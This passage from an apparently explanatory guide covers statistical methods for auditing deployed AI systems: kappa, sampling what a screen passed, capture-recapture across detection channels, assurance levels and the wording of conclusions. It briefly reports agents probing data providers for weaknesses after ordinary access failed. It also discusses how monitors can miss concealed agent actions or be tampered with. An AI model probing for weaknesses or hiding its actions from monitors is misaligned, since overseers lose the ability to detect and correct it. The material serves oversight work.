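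Auditors often report the percentage of cases on which two reviewers agreed. For a rare harm, this figure is high almost automatically. Suppose two reviewers read the same 10,000 conversations and each labels 10 as harmful, with no overlap. They still agree on 99.8% of the conversations, because both label nearly everything harmless.

A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

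Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each kept the same number of each label but assigned them at random. Here it is also about 99.8%, so kappa is roughly zero. If eight of one reviewer's ten conversations were also among the other's ten, raw agreement would rise only to 99.96%, but kappa would rise to 0.8.

Even a kappa of 1 doesn't prove that two reviewers are accurate, since both may miss the same things. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested a language model as a reviewer of software requirements, the written statements of what a program must do. The model almost always missed correctness errors, and its miss rate hardly changed from one run to the next (the standard deviation was 0.03). Someone who checked only whether the runs agreed would have thought the model reliable.

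Disagreement between reviewers is a useful warning, but their agreement provides little reassurance if they tend to make the same mistakes. For medical conversations, a clinician and a safety engineer would probably make a better pair than two engineers with the same training. Planting cases with known answers can then show whether the reviewers are right as well as consistent.

### Reading what the screen passed

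If an automatic screen flags nothing, either the records are harmless or the screen doesn't work. Auditors find out which by reading a random sample of the records it passed.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's AI agent for taking food and drink orders, using test conversations for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judged each conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 separate defects.

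The judge had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it marked down 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. An auditor who saw only the gate's results might have recommended a better judge, when the company first needed to connect the existing one to the gate.

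The system did better with faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than with faults that show only when replies are compared. In one test, a customer fills a cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then asks to confirm the order anyway. A reviewer who reads only the last reply can't tell that the order is dangerous. Auditors should read whole conversations when they sample what a screen passed.

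The correction for judges' mistakes described in the section on rare harm doesn't help when no records were labelled harmful. It scales up the share of records labelled harmful, so the estimate stays at zero.

These were software-generated conversations from one company's study of its own product, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The more careful review also raised false alarms. In another batch, it flagged 147 suspected problems, and a second check confirmed 85 and rejected 22.

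### Comparing two detection channels

Suppose a company's monitoring finds 60 incidents in a year, users report 40, and 15 appear on both lists. The company then knows of 60 + 40 − 15 = 85 separate incidents. The overlap gives a clue to how many it doesn't know about. Monitoring found 15 of the 40 incidents that users reported, or 37.5%. If it found the same share of all incidents, then its 60 finds are 37.5% of the total:

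estimated total = 60 × 40 ÷ 15 = 160

This leaves 75 incidents that neither channel found:

| | Users reported | Users did not report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring found | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Monitoring missed | 25 | 75 (estimated) | 100 |
| Total | 40 | 120 | 160 |

Ecologists call this method capture–recapture. They mark some of the fish in a lake, let them go, and estimate the population from the share of marked fish in a second catch.

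The estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on a small overlap. An overlap of 20 would give a total of 120, and an overlap of 10 would give 240. The 95% range is roughly 120 to 240. The auditor also has to match the lists carefully, because if staff fail to recognise that an alert and a complaint describe the same event, the overlap shrinks and the estimate grows.

A bigger problem is that the channels are seldom independent. An agent that deletes a customer's files is likely to trigger an alert and also a complaint, while subtle mistakes may cause neither. Suppose there were really 250 incidents:

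| Kind of incident | True number | Monitoring found | Users reported | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Subtle | 200 | 30 | 20 | 3 |
| Total | 250 | 60 | 40 | 15 |

Each channel's total and the overlap are the same as before, so the auditor would still estimate 160. But the company has missed 165 incidents, not 75. The obvious cases inflate the overlap, which makes both channels look more thorough than they are. Estimating obvious and subtle incidents separately would give the right answer, but the figure for subtle incidents would be based on an overlap of only three incidents.

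The estimate can also be too high. This happens when monitoring blocks an agent's action before the user notices anything, so few incidents appear on both lists. An auditor should therefore find out how each channel works before deciding which way the estimate is likely to be wrong.

In March 2026, OpenAI said that its monitor for internal coding agents had flagged everything its employees had independently reported, as well as problems they had not reported. The overlap would then equal the number of employee reports, so the formula would estimate zero unseen incidents. That would be too optimistic. If there had been 20 reports, the monitor could still be missing up to about 14% of the incidents that employees notice. Employees also tend to report what is easy to see, which a monitor should find too. The statement is therefore good evidence that the monitor catches obvious misbehaviour,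 but weak evidence that it would catch an agent that hides its actions. Planted attacks designed to evade the monitor would be a better test.

The comparison also misses settings that neither channel covers. OpenAI's statement, like its 99.9% figure, did not cover test environments. Similarly, if monitoring and user reports both come from a consumer app, the estimate of 160 leaves out private clouds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that the companies that build and run AI systems may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those whose effects are spread thinly across many people.

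Auditors should therefore look for at least one source of information outside the company. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that an independent laboratory found agents probing public data providers for weaknesses as early as March 2026, after they had failed to get the data in ordinary ways. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) analysed 480 AI incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24, or 5%. The true share is probably higher, because companies have little reason to publicise problems they find and fix themselves, but the figure suggests that a company's own records can omit a lot of what outsiders notice.

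### What the four assurance levels take on trust

These checks measure honest mistakes better than deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an auditor has verified and how much the auditor has taken on trust:

| Level | Time and access | Taken on trust | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; tests through developer access, some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
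| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, incident records and staff from several teams | That the sampled areas are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Problems in unsampled systems; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; all models, decisions and relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers |
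| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

In January 2026, they considered only the first level, AAL-1, achievable immediately. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

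The levels help describe access and trust, but they don't specify how many records an auditor must read, how to select them or how low a prevalence the audit must rule out. One AAL-2 auditor might read 300 conversations and another 30,000. If neither found any harm, the first could rule out a prevalence above about 1% and the second above about 0.01%, yet both could claim moderate assurance.

AAL-2 assumes that the sampled areas are representative. Random selection would justify that assumption for everything in the sampling frame, but an auditor who picks the best-documented product can only hope it is true. Even at AAL-4, an auditor could be certain that the logs are genuine and still have read too few of them to find dangerous medical advice. An audit report should therefore give the sample and the detection rate alongside the AAL.

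### Wording the conclusion

Suppose auditors read 30,000 conversations from the consumer app and find no dangerous medical advice. The company might like to publish this sentence:

> "An independent audit found no dangerous medical advice, confirming that our AI assistant is safe."

The first half is true, but the second doesn't follow from it, because the auditors read only part of one setting's records and looked for only one kind of harm. A sound version of the same result is longer:

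> "The auditors randomly sampled 30,000 of the consumer app's 600,000 conversations from the year to 30 September 2026 and found no dangerous medical advice. The company knew the date of the audit but could not alter the logs or influence the sample. Reviewers recognised 40 of 50 planted cases. Allowing for cases they may have missed, the auditors conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 1 in 6,700 of the app's conversations contained such advice. The auditors did not examine private clouds, developer access, internal use or test environments, and make no claim about them. This conclusion expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, its instructions or its safety filters."

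The upper bound comes from the rule of three, adjusted for reviewers' mistakes. The auditors used 67%, the low end of the range for the detection rate, instead of 80%:

3 ÷ (30,000 × 0.67) ≈ 1 in 6,700

That still allows about 90 dangerous conversations in the year. Stating this figure lets readers debate whether it is acceptable. If many of the conversations came from the same users, the auditors would also have to raise the bound, for the reasons given in the section on sampling.

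The sentence about notice matters little here because the conversations had already taken place, but it would have mattered a lot if the auditors had watched staff respond to alerts.

The expiry date follows a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that findings should state their conditions explicitly and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Choosing the date takes judgement, and six months may be too long for a product that changes every few weeks. The auditors would also need automatic notice of changes to know when the conclusion has lapsed.

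The auditors can decline to give a number for the settings they did not examine. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sorts estimates into four tiers. An analyst reads a Tier 1 estimate directly from an authoritative source and builds a Tier 2 estimate from partial ones, as in the two-channel calculation. At Tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or the experts can't agree, the case falls into Tier 4 and the analyst gives no estimate. For private clouds, a range of "between 5 and 5,000 harmful conversations" would be less useful than saying that nobody knows, and readers could easily mistake the range for a measurement.

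A company will probably want to quote only the sentence saying that the audit found nothing. The auditors' contract could require any public summary to include the upper bound, the settings the audit left out and the expiry date. That would add about 40 words to a press release.
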